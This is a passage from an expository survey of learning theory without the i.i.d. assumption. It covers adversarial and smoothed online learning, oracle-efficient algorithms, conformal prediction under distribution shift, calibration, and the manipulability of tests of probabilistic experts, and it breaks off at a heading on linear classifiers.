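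Wolpert illustrates the approach with a simplified rule that copies whichever of two methods is ahead, and says it does better than staying with either one, whatever the sequences are. This claim is too strong, because the rule is deterministic. If the method it copies always fails in the next round while the other succeeds, the rule is always wrong, yet one of the two methods is right at least half the time. The guarantee holds for the weighted versions, which Schurz relies on.

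The two also disagree about which prior distribution is reasonable, if one must choose. Schurz favours a uniform distribution over frequencies, so for ten binary outcomes, each possible number of ones from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. Under a uniform distribution over patterns, each of the 1,024 sequences is equally likely, which gives five ones a probability of about 25% and ten ones a probability of 0.1%. After ten ones in a row, the probability that the next outcome is a one is 11/12 under Schurz's prior and 1/2 under the uniform prior over patterns. Wolpert objects that statistical physics rests on uniform distributions over patterns, which thousands of experiments have confirmed. This is good evidence against treating Schurz's prior as universal, but it does not support the other prior outside physics, and Wolpert says that he does not recommend any single prior.

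Schurz's argument gives a reason to imitate successful methods to anyone content to be judged against a fixed list of methods. But it doesn't support the expectation that any method on the list will predict better than a coin flip, which is what Hume's question was about.

### Bisecting the line

The exponential-weights bound depends on ln N, so it is infinite for an infinite class of rules. For i.i.d. data, the VC dimension could replace the size of the class in the bound. This replacement fails against an adversary, even for threshold rules on a line, which have VC dimension 1.

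Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let each rule predict 1 for inputs above its threshold and 0 for the rest. The adversary first presents 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary announces that the label is 0, so the true threshold is at 1/2 or above. The next input is 3/4. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary announces that the label is 1, which places the threshold between 1/2 and 3/4. The adversary then presents 5/8. Each round halves the interval of possible thresholds, but the interval never becomes empty. After T rounds the learner has made T errors, and some rule in the class has made none. Randomising helps the learner only a little, because the adversary can choose each label by a coin toss and still cause T/2 errors on average.

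In the 1980s, Nick Littlestone identified the quantity that governs this game. It is defined using a tree with an input at the top, where each of the input's two possible labels leads to another input, and so on down. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the greatest depth of such a tree in which every path of labels from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary who moves down the tree and always contradicts the learner forces one error per level. For thresholds, the tree of midpoints goes on forever, so the dimension is infinite.

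Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, compare the regret achievable with i.i.d. and adversarial inputs. It is of order √(VC dimension × T) in the i.i.d. case and √(Littlestone dimension × T) in the adversarial case, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite for most natural classes. Raman, Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, remark that for this reason researchers often regard the Littlestone dimension as an impossibility result.

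The impossibility depends on unlimited precision. If the records give credit growth to a hundredth of a percentage point, between 0 and 50, there are only about 5,000 thresholds. A learner can predict by majority vote among the thresholds that fit all the labels so far. Each error then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner errs at most 12 times if one threshold labels every record correctly. If none does, exponential weights limits the regret to 206 in 10,000 rounds. Useful guarantees are therefore possible for rounded data even when the Littlestone dimension without rounding is infinite, but they get worse as the measurements become finer.

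### Limiting the adversary's aim

To recover a guarantee for the infinite class, theorists must restore some assumption about the inputs. The older approach is to assume that the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart in time. Such assumptions are called mixing conditions. For example, if quarters more than ten apart are nearly independent, 400 quarters of data contain roughly as much information as 40 independent observations, and the i.i.d. theory applies with the smaller number as the sample size. Most of these results also require the process to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time.

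The user of such a guarantee needs to know how fast the dependence fades. In his annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, updated since), Shalizi complains that one early method requires a mixing rate that nobody knew how to estimate, and adds that he and two colleagues later found a way. He also lists a result by Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel that does not require mixing. If the VC dimension is finite, sample error rates converge to the true ones for every rule in the class at once under any ergodic process (roughly, a stationary one whose long-run averages settle at fixed values). But the convergence may be arbitrarily slow, so the result does not show how large a sample is needed.

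None of this helps against an opponent who reacts to the learner. Smoothed online learning, which Rakhlin and colleagues introduced in 2011, keeps the opponent and limits its aim. In each round the adversary looks at everything that has happened and chooses a probability distribution p_t, and chance then draws the input from p_t. The adversary may choose any distribution whose density is at most 1/σ relative to a fixed base distribution μ. In other words, for every set A of inputs,

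p_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ.

The adversary can still choose any labels. If σ = 1, it has to use μ in every round, so the inputs are i.i.d. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears.

Suppose μ describes all the mail a provider might handle and σ is 0.1. Spammers can then make any kind of message up to ten times as common as it is under μ. A kind that makes up 0.1% of mail under μ can rise to 1% overnight in response to the filter and vanish the next day. But a kind with a share of zero under μ can never appear, and real spammers are most likely to violate this part of the assumption.

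The adversary's bisection strategy fails under this restriction because it requires placing inputs in ever smaller intervals. Let μ be uniform between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, and suppose that some threshold fits all the labels. The learner tracks the interval of thresholds still possible and predicts using its midpoint. Errors occur only when an input falls inside the interval, and each error at least halves it. After 17 errors, the interval's length is at most 1/131,072. The probability that an input falls inside it is at most ten times that length, or less than 1 in 13,000 per round, so the expected number of further errors is below 1. The expected total is therefore below 18, whereas the unrestricted adversary could force 10,000 errors.

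### Known and unknown base distributions

That learner used its knowledge of μ to find the middle of the interval. Knowing μ helps with other classes too. For a class of VC dimension d, a learner who knows μ can choose a finite list of rules such that every rule in the class agrees with some rule on the list except on a region of small probability under μ. A smoothed adversary seldom produces points in these regions. The logarithm of the length of the list is of order d ln(2T/σ), so exponential weights applied to the list has regret of order √(dT ln(2T/σ)). Because σ appears only inside the logarithm, a much more powerful adversary increases this bound only slightly.

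PAC learning relies on i.i.d. data but does not require the learner to know the distribution, so researchers set out to remove the assumption that a learner facing a smoothed adversary knows the base distribution. Adam Block, Alexander Rakhlin and Abhishek Shetty took the first step in 2024. They showed that empirical risk minimisation (choosing the rule with the fewest errors so far) has low regret under an unknown base distribution if some rule in the class predicts the labels correctly apart from random noise. Intuitively, a rule with a good record can fail badly only on inputs unlike the earlier ones, and a smoothed adversary can produce only a limited number of these.

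Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, dropped the condition on the labels. His algorithm, R-Cover, lists one rule for each way of labelling the inputs seen so far and applies a method like exponential weights to the list. Because the list can work poorly on new inputs, the algorithm makes new lists over nested periods of different lengths. A simpler version with periods of equal length has a regret of order T^(2/3). The nested version achieves √(dT/σ), apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't require σ to be known.

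In this rate, σ is no longer inside a logarithm. For a game of a million rounds, the table shows how much each rate grows relative to its value at σ = 1 as the adversary becomes stronger.

| σ | Known base, √(dT ln(2T/σ)) | Unknown base, √(dT/σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 32 |

Knowing the base makes a real difference, because an adversary can hide a bisection inside an unknown one. Before the game, the adversary tosses a coin 250 times and works out the 250 midpoints that a bisection with those labels would visit. The base gives half its weight to one harmless point, whose label is always 0, and spreads the other half evenly over the midpoints, so each has a weight of 0.2%. With σ = 0.1, the adversary can raise one midpoint at a time to 2%. It does this for 40 rounds per midpoint, in order, and puts the remaining weight in each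 round on the harmless point. Each midpoint has a 55% chance of appearing at least once, and when it first appears, nothing the learner has seen reveals its label, which was set by a coin toss. Any learner that doesn't know the base therefore makes at least 69 errors on average in 10,000 rounds, although some threshold makes none. A learner that knew the base could do much better, because whether each midpoint lies to the left or right of the previous one reveals the previous one's label.

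(The example needs inputs with about 75 decimal places, which no credit statistic has. Rounding protects a learner here just as it did against plain bisection.)

Blanchard gives a general lower bound. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d for which every learner can expect, against some smoothed adversary, at least

(1/12) √(dT(1 − σ)/σ)

errors, or T/24 if that is smaller, even when a rule in the class is perfect. With d = 10, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this comes to 2,622 errors. With i.i.d. data and a perfect rule in the class, the number of errors would be of order d ln T, which is 138 before constants.

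The upper bound is less useful at this scale. It contains an unspecified constant and a factor of (ln T)^(5/2), which is about 710 for a million rounds. Even if the constant is 1, the bound permits 22 million errors in a million rounds, so it is vacuous. It falls below the number of rounds only after about six billion rounds. Results of this kind establish how regret grows but do not predict an error rate.

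Later work has found the same penalty for other losses. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study squared loss and prove upper and lower bounds for linear predictors that match up to logarithmic factors. With at least two features, the best possible regret grows like √T for every σ below 1, but only like ln T when σ is exactly 1. Even a slight departure from i.i.d. inputs therefore changes the rate, though its effect is small at first. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study forecasters who announce probabilities and incur a large loss for confident mistakes. They find that not knowing the base makes the problem harder in general, even when some member of the class gives the true probabilities of the labels.

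### The cost of computing

Exponential weights stores one weight for every expert, which is easy for 100 experts but infeasible for the classes that practitioners use. Chen and Yu's algorithm, which they present as purely theoretical, keeps a weight for each of (2T + 1)^T hypotheses, or about 10^230 weights for T = 100 rounds.

With i.i.d. data, a learner can often use optimisation software to find a rule with few errors on the training set, instead of checking every rule in the class one by one. Theorists model such software as an "oracle", an imaginary subroutine that returns the best rule for any data set. They call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it runs fast, not counting the time taken by its calls to the oracle.

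Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that this shortcut is not available against an unrestricted adversary. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as showing that online learning can remain computationally intractable even with access to the oracle and a finite class. The regret bound for a large finite class is therefore correct, but it may be unachievable in practice because of the computation required rather than a lack of data.

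The problem persisted for some time even when the inputs were i.i.d. from an unknown distribution and an adversary chose only the labels. According to *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026), the algorithms with near-optimal regret took time proportional to the size of the class, while the efficient one had regret of order √d · T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000. The paper gives an algorithm that is both efficient and close to optimal, but it requires the adversary to draw its labelling rules from a fixed class that is not too rich.

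In October 2026 Voitovych and colleagues removed the remaining assumptions about both the labels and the base. In each round, their algorithm draws a fresh random number from a normal distribution for every past example. It then calls the oracle to find the rule that minimises the past losses plus a noise term, and predicts with that rule. In the noise term, each random number is multiplied by the rule's prediction on its example. The noise serves the same purpose as random picking in exponential weights. Without it, the learner would always choose the rule with the smallest past loss, and a single changed label could make it switch to a very different rule. The algorithm calls the oracle once per round and does not need to know the base, σ or the number of rounds.

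Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), again up to logarithmic factors. This is √d times the best possible rate, or 10 times for a class of VC dimension 100. The extra factor may be avoidable, since Gon Buzaglo and Hazan concurrently and independently obtained √(dT) with a similar algorithm for i.i.d. inputs and labels chosen by an adversary. According to the paper's AI-use statement, the decisive change to normally distributed noise came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the authors completed the proof with the model and checked every claim themselves.

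### Which restrictions are enough

Smoothness is a sufficient restriction on the adversary, but a weaker one might do. Blanchard and colleagues consider an adversary who must choose each round's distribution from some family U, and ask which families allow a learner to succeed with every class of finite VC dimension. The families that do are those for which there is a base distribution μ and a function ρ, with ρ(ε) tending to 0 as ε does, such that for every p in U and every set A,

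p(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)).

They call this condition generalised smoothness. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(ε) = ε/σ. With ρ(ε) = √ε, the adversary could give a set of base weight 0.01% a probability of up to 1%, and a set of base weight 0.0001% a probability of up to 0.1%. The ratio of probability to base weight can grow without limit as sets get rarer, but the probability itself still shrinks to zero.

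The proof that the condition is necessary uses bisection again. If a family violates the condition, there are infinitely many separate regions of the input space, each of which the adversary can hit with a probability of at least some fixed ε. The adversary labels these regions with the fractions between 0 and 1, arranges them in that order, and bisects them as it would bisect points on a line. This causes errors in a fixed share of the rounds. Normal distributions with a fixed spread and an arbitrary mean violate the condition, because those with means of 0, 10, 20 and so on hardly overlap. Random noise in the inputs therefore isn't enough to protect the learner if the adversary can move the noise anywhere.

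If the inputs may be arranged in any order, the same argument shows that a family outside the condition also rules out a weaker kind of success, in which the share of errors tends to 0 at no guaranteed speed. This holds even for threshold rules. The result concerns learning every class of finite VC dimension, so a particular class may still be learnable against a much less restricted adversary, as any finite class is.

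### Knowing something about future inputs

Bisection also requires the adversary to pick each input after announcing the previous label. In the transductive setting, the adversary must instead reveal all the inputs at the start and can keep only the labels secret. Thresholds can label 10,000 points in only 10,001 ways. If one threshold labels every point correctly, a learner that predicts with the majority of the labellings still possible makes at most 13 mistakes.

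Raman and colleagues extend it to predicting quantities, and to learners who have only an imperfect forecast of the inputs. Their example is a building manager who predicts energy use from the temperature and the number of occupants. The manager has weather forecasts and room bookings but cannot know what people will switch on. If a perfect forecast of the inputs would give regret of order √T, and the actual forecast is wrong in about √T rounds, their bound is of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. When the forecast is useless, the algorithm does no worse than the ordinary worst-case guarantee, although for many classes that guarantee is trivial.

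A simulator is a weaker aid than a forecast because it produces typical sequences without indicating which one will occur. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner can run a program that generates sequences from the same process as the inputs. This process can have any amount of dependence over time and need not be mixing or stationary. They also assume that the correct labelling rule is fixed before the inputs are generated, so the labels cannot respond to the learner. If that rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d and the simulator is exact, enough simulated sequences reduce the regret to order d ln T, as with i.i.d. data.

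The guarantee weakens quickly when the simulator is inexact. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true process and the simulator, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. With N simulated sequences, the regret bound includes a term of order

K · T / log₂(1 + N/T).

For K = 1 and T = 10,000, reducing this term to 1,000 errors takes about ten million simulated sequences, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 100 takes about 10^34. The paper proves that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable. It also shows that if no rule in the class is perfect, the regret can be proportional to T even with an exact simulator of this kind and a class of VC dimension 1.

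Both difficulties disappear if the simulator can start from the actual history and generate continuations, as a weather model does. The regret is then of order √(dT(1 + K)) whether or not the class contains a perfect rule, and the algorithm is oracle-efficient. This approach covers some processes that smoothness handles badly, such as an object drifting through n-dimensional space with normally distributed noise at each step. A fixed base distribution has to allow for every place the object might go, so 1/σ must grow exponentially with n. If it doubles with each dimension, it reaches about 10^15 in 50 dimensions. For a broad family of such processes, Voitovych and colleagues obtain a regret that grows more slowly than T, with a running time polynomial in n and T, even if the learner does not know which process in the family it faces.

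Their most general result does not need a purpose-built simulator. It assumes only that some program could generate the inputs in a number of steps bounded by a known polynomial in T. If physical processes are efficiently computable, this is about as weak as an assumption about nature can be. The learner uses a universal simulator, which mixes the outputs of all such programs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. For every process of this kind, the share of errors tends to 0, at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest program that can generate the process. But the class must contain a perfect rule, and the running time includes a factor of order T^d, which is about 10^40 for 10,000 rounds and a VC dimension of 10.

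## Prediction sets and forecasts that pass a test without knowledge

The learners described so far make few errors only if some rule in their class is good. A learner that outputs a set of labels can avoid this condition, because the set is guaranteed only to contain the true label a given share of the time, say 90%. The learner can start from any model, since a bad model just leads to larger sets. But a method that ignores the data can satisfy the guarantee too, and the less one assumes about the data, the harder it is to do better than that method.

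### Ranking past errors

The technique is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since 1999. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A model trained on earlier patients predicts a single number. To turn it into a range with 90% coverage, the doctor needs results from 99 more patients whose data were not used in training.

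1. Compute the model's error for each of the 99 patients, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual drop.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. For the new patient, output every value within q of the model's prediction.

If q is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12, the range runs from 6 to 18.

The proof assumes that the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The range contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than q, which happens exactly when it is among the 90 smallest. Without ties, the range therefore contains the true value with probability 90/100, and ties can only increase this probability.

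In general, for n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α, q is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With eight patients and 90% coverage, k is 9, but there are only eight errors, so the method has to output every possible value.

Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeability fails when the distribution of the data changes over time, for example if a hospital's patients are getting older.

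The 90% is an average over both calibration samples and new patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, separates the two with a PAC-type guarantee. For i.i.d. data and 99 calibration examples, his formula gives a 95% chance that the finished rule will miss at most about 15.4% of future patients.

A doctor with a ten-sided die can match the 90% coverage without any model or data. The doctor rolls the die and outputs the empty set if it shows a 1, and the whole number line if it shows anything else. Coverage alone therefore doesn't measure the quality of a prediction, and the user must also look at the size of the sets. Under exchangeability this is not a serious problem. Barber and colleagues cite a result that, in some settings with an accurate model, conformal ranges are almost as narrow as the ranges someone could give if they knew the distribution.

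### Coverage for each individual input

A patient wants a range that is reliable for people like them, and average coverage doesn't ensure this. If 5% of patients are under 25, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall, as long as they cover about 94.7% of the others. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement. For every distribution and almost every input x, the set must contain the true label with probability at least 90% given that x is the input.

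*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows that this requirement is useless when inputs are continuous, so that no exact input ever repeats. Vovk proves a version of the result using their ideas. The argument compares two distributions that we can't tell apart from the data. Suppose a method with 90% conditional coverage learns from 1,000 examples, and a region around x is so small that a new example falls in it with probability one in a million. If we change the distribution only inside that region, so that labels there are spread evenly over a range of length M, the method's set at x must contain at least 90% of that range on average. But the chance that any of the 1,000 examples falls in the region is at most 0.1%, so the method nearly always gets the same data under both distributions. Its set under the original distribution must therefore contain at least 89.9%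 of the range on average. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the expected length of the set is infinite.

Vovk showed that, for a finite list of labels, each label must appear in the set with probability at least 90%. With ten possible diagnoses, the set therefore contains at least nine on average. The die also produces nine on average, and it has conditional coverage because its roll doesn't depend on the input. No method that meets the requirement can produce smaller sets on average, so the die is optimal by this measure even though it is useless for diagnosis.

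Inputs that do repeat are an exception. If many patients share exactly the same recorded features, the doctor can calibrate on those patients alone.

Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker requirement that would still protect patients. They first asked for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to cover 99% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. But with 99 calibration patients, 99% coverage means using the largest error among them, and protecting groups of 1% in the same way takes at least 999 calibration patients. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce appreciably shorter ranges than this crude one, except a variant of it that sometimes outputs the empty set.

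The requirement becomes useful when someone fixes a limited collection of groups in advance. For separate groups, such as age bands, calibrating within each one is enough, so twenty groups with 99 patients each need 1,980 patients. For overlapping groups, what is achievable depends on the collection's VC dimension. If it is well below the number of calibration examples times the smallest group's share, a version of the method gives ranges close to the best of their type. If the groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way, where n is the number of examples, no method does much better than the crude one.

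Other researchers restore assumptions about the distribution. If it is smooth, Lei and Wasserman's sets approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. Their average coverage holds at every sample size without that assumption. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), Zhang and Candès obtain approximate coverage for individual inputs by assuming that the errors follow a mixture distribution. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes finite-sample results of this kind as mathematically less satisfying but possibly very promising in practice.

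### Adjusting the target after each miss

Conformal prediction needs old errors to be representative of new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption for predictions made in sequence. Their method keeps a working miss rate α_t, which starts at α_1. In round t it builds the set from the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors. Afterwards it sets

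α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares the method to a feedback controller, of which a thermostat is a familiar example. It works only if the true label becomes known after each prediction.

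When α_t is below 0, the method outputs every label, so it can't miss and α_t must rise. When α_t is above 1, the method outputs no label, so it must miss and α_t falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of misses),

and since the left side can't be large,

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

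With α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the right side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091. The method misses between 909 and 1,091 times on any sequence, because the proof uses no property of the data.

The bound depends on the two extreme outputs. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to safety analysis with unreliable learned models of the environment, states the bound provided that α_t is not restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

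Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a step size of 0.005 and a standard forecasting model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed miss rate, coverage fell far below 90% for some shares, including Fannie Mae's in the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, since the same calculation for a 500-day window allows the miss rate to be up to 40 percentage points from its target.

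### A useless method with perfect coverage

A method that repeatedly outputs every label for nine rounds and no label in the tenth also satisfies the bound on arbitrary sequences. After 10,000 rounds it has missed exactly 1,000 times, which is closer to the target than the adaptive method can guarantee.

Against an adversary that sees each set and picks a label outside it whenever possible, the adaptive method ends up doing much the same thing. If the working rate starts at 0.1, twelve misses in a row bring it below 0. The method then outputs every label until the rate recovers, narrows its set for one round, misses, and goes back to outputting every label for nine rounds. The adversary can make any deterministic method miss in any round where the method leaves out a label, so the method can keep its misses to 10% only by outputting every label in 90% of rounds. In the worst case, then, nobody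 can guarantee both coverage and small sets, and the repetitive method is as good as any, which is again Dalrymple's sense of "trivial".

Requiring coverage within groups does not exclude the useless method. If the method uses the die instead of a fixed cycle, it covers 90% of the young, 90% of the old, and 90% of any other group that doesn't depend on the die. A limit on set size would exclude it, but against this adversary the limit would also exclude every other method with 90% coverage.

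A more workable remedy is to penalize unnecessarily large sets as well as misses, and to ask for low regret. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) does so with the pinball loss. In each round, let β be the working rate at which the set would only just have contained the true label. A rate below β makes the set larger than necessary, and the loss is 0.1 times the gap between the rate and β (for a target of 0.1). A rate above β produces a miss, and the loss is 0.9 times the gap. If the data are exchangeable, β is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A constant rate of 0.1 then has an average loss of 0.045 per round, compared with 0.09 for the useless method, which alternates between rates of 0 and 1. A bound on regret would detect this difference, although the calculation does not show that the best constant rate produces small sets on other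 data.

The paper also uses this loss to control coverage over short periods, assuming that the distribution of errors is smooth. This assumption is much milder than those behind the 2021 short-term result, which required that the data follow a hidden Markov model (one driven by an unobserved state that changes at random), that the amount of change be known, and that the prediction model never be refitted.

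The original bound is weak in the early rounds. After 100 rounds with the settings above, it allows the miss rate to be 91 percentage points from the target. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) changes the update rule to control the running average miss rate at all times, apart from a small permitted chance of failure. The new rule makes smaller updates and starts from a much lower working rate, at most 0.001 with the same target and step size. Whenever the working rate is zero or negative, the procedure abstains, which amounts to outputting every label. The stronger guarantee therefore comes with more uninformative rounds, but it still requires no assumptions about the data.

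### Calibrated forecasts on any sequence

The useless method has one feature that a stricter test could catch. In the rounds in which it outputs no label, its coverage is zero. A tester could therefore group rounds by what the forecaster announced and demand the right frequency in each group. Meteorologists have long applied this test, calibration, to probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and so on. The usual score is

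C = Σ_p (n_p / t)(r_p − p)²,

where t is the number of days, n_p is the number of days with forecast p, and r_p is the share of those days on which it rained. Perfect calibration gives a score of 0.

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every group is wrong by at least 50 percentage points and the score is at least 0.25. But Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather, without knowing any meteorology.

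The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) proves a slightly weaker version by treating the problem as a game against Nature. Suppose the forecaster uses whole percentages and the number of days is large. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomisation, the forecaster could calculate the probability of rain for each day and round it. These forecasts would be correct to within a percentage point, and so nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a player in a finite game of this kind who commits first to a randomised strategy can guarantee as much as one who knows the opponent's strategy. Some randomised forecasting method therefore has an expected score of at most 0.01 against every strategy of Nature. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that the best rate at which randomised forecasters can reduce calibration error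 is, in general, of order 1/√T.

Calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. A stricter tester could check the even days separately, or the days after two dry ones. However, for any countable list of such checks, even the list of all checks that a computer program can carry out, some randomised forecaster passes them all in the long run.

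### Tests of experts

Alvaro Sandroni showed that the weakness is not peculiar to calibration. The theorem in Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, applies to every test that meets these conditions:

- The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of rounds.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes and on the forecasts that the expert actually made.
- Whatever process generates the outcomes, an expert who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

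For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can randomize their forecasts so that they pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

The reason is easy to see when the test lasts one day. Suppose ε is 5%. On some days the probability of rain is 50%, and a true expert will forecast that. If the test failed this forecast after rain, it would fail the expert half the time, so it has to pass a forecast of 50% whatever the weather. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by forecasting 50%. This no longer works over ten days. If 50% is the right forecast every day, the chance of rain on all ten is one in 1,024, so the test may fail someone who forecast 50% every day after ten days of rain. Sandroni's proof covers longer tests with another minimax argument. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy would pass by announcing its probabilities, so some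 randomised strategy passes without that knowledge.

Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help. Foster and Vohra point out that a tester who picks at random from several good tests is in effect using one good test, which the forecaster can prepare for. A scoring rule such as log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, is also hard to use as a test, because the tester needs to know how unpredictable the weather is to decide whether a score is good enough. The rule does work for comparing two forecasters.

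The theorem concerns what a test can reveal. A forecaster who only wants calibrated forecasts may welcome it, but it is bad news for a tester. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) observe in *A nonmanipulable test* that a tester who uses this kind of test on a strategic expert knows the verdict with near certainty before any data arrive.

### Ways around the theorem

Eran Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only predictions and outcomes and would pass a true expert, even if the test runs forever. The proof assumes that the test meets a technical condition, which any test one could write down would satisfy.

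Olszewski and Sandroni instead let the test examine the expert's whole theory, including the forecasts it would have made if the weather had been different. Their test passes the true theory with probability one, and for every way of choosing a theory at random, there are data sequences on which the expert is certain to fail. These sequences form a large set in the topological sense, but they may be improbable. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant expert can find a strategy that passes with near certainty if one of those processes generates the data. The basic test is also impractical because it needs an infinite sequence. Other versions reject after finitely many rounds, but the number of rounds can be enormous.

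Limits on forecasters' computing power offer a more practical defence. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test whose outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring such numbers, which no known algorithm does efficiently. The strategy in Sandroni's theorem can therefore be far harder to carry out than the test, but this result doesn't show that the tests in common use are hard to cheat on.

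One can also require the test to pass true experts only on some processes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes, as conformal prediction does, that the outcomes are exchangeable. It constructs a test that correct forecasts are likely to pass and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Requiring the forecaster to use exchangeable theories doesn't help if the test must still pass true experts on every process, because an ignorant forecaster can again pass.

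Several experts are easier to test than one, provided that at least one is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes an earlier test that compares the probabilities two experts gave to what happened. If one expert knows the process and the other knows nothing, either the test identifies the informed one or their forecasts end up close together, in which case failing to identify the informed one does little harm. The assumption that at least one expert is informed is essential, because if none is, all of them can pass comparative tests by forecasting strategically.

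*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. The tester looks for terms that informed experts will accept and charlatans will refuse. The paper shows that such terms exist when experts can acquire further information, because what they expect to learn makes the contract worth more to them in the cases where they would otherwise be most reluctant to sign.

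### Showing that every model in a class is wrong

Instead of testing one expert, a tester may want to show that no model in a whole class is perfect. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, ask when n i.i.d. examples can establish this for every possible distribution. They look for a lower bound on the risk of the best model in the class that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. Reporting 0 with probability 1 − α and infinity otherwise meets this requirement but is again useless. A bound is informative only if it is positive with probability noticeably greater than α.

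The answer depends on how many examples the class can always fit without error. If this capacity is below n, α times the lowest training error in the class is a valid lower bound on the best risk in the class. For example, if α is 5% and the best-fitting model misclassifies 20% of the training set, the bound is 1%.

If the capacity N is far greater than n², no informative bound exists. Suppose we draw a pool of N examples from the true distribution, then draw n examples from the pool with replacement. Some model fits the whole pool, so the best risk under this sampling procedure is 0, and a valid bound can be positive with probability at most α. The n examples look exactly like draws from the true distribution unless the same member of the pool is drawn twice, which has probability at most n²/(2N). Under the true distribution, the bound is therefore positive with probability at most α + n²/(2N).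 With 1,000 examples, a capacity of 100 million and α = 5%, this limit is 5.5%, hardly more than the useless solution achieves.

When a class's capacity is between n and n², where n is the number of examples, capacity alone does not determine whether the data can show that no model in the class is perfect. Take 1,000 examples with continuous labels, all different, and consider functions that take at most 135,000 different values. Some function of this kind fits all the examples, so the training error is 0. But if one of them were perfect for the whole distribution, at least two of the 1,000 labels would coincide with a probability of at least 97.5%, as in the birthday problem. The absence of repeated labels is therefore good evidence that no model in the class is perfect. For linear models with normally distributed inputs and 101,001 features, however, any valid lower bound at the 5% level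 on the smallest error in the class is positive at most 10% of the time, even though this class has less capacity.

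## Linear classifiers: testing an assumption instead of trusting it

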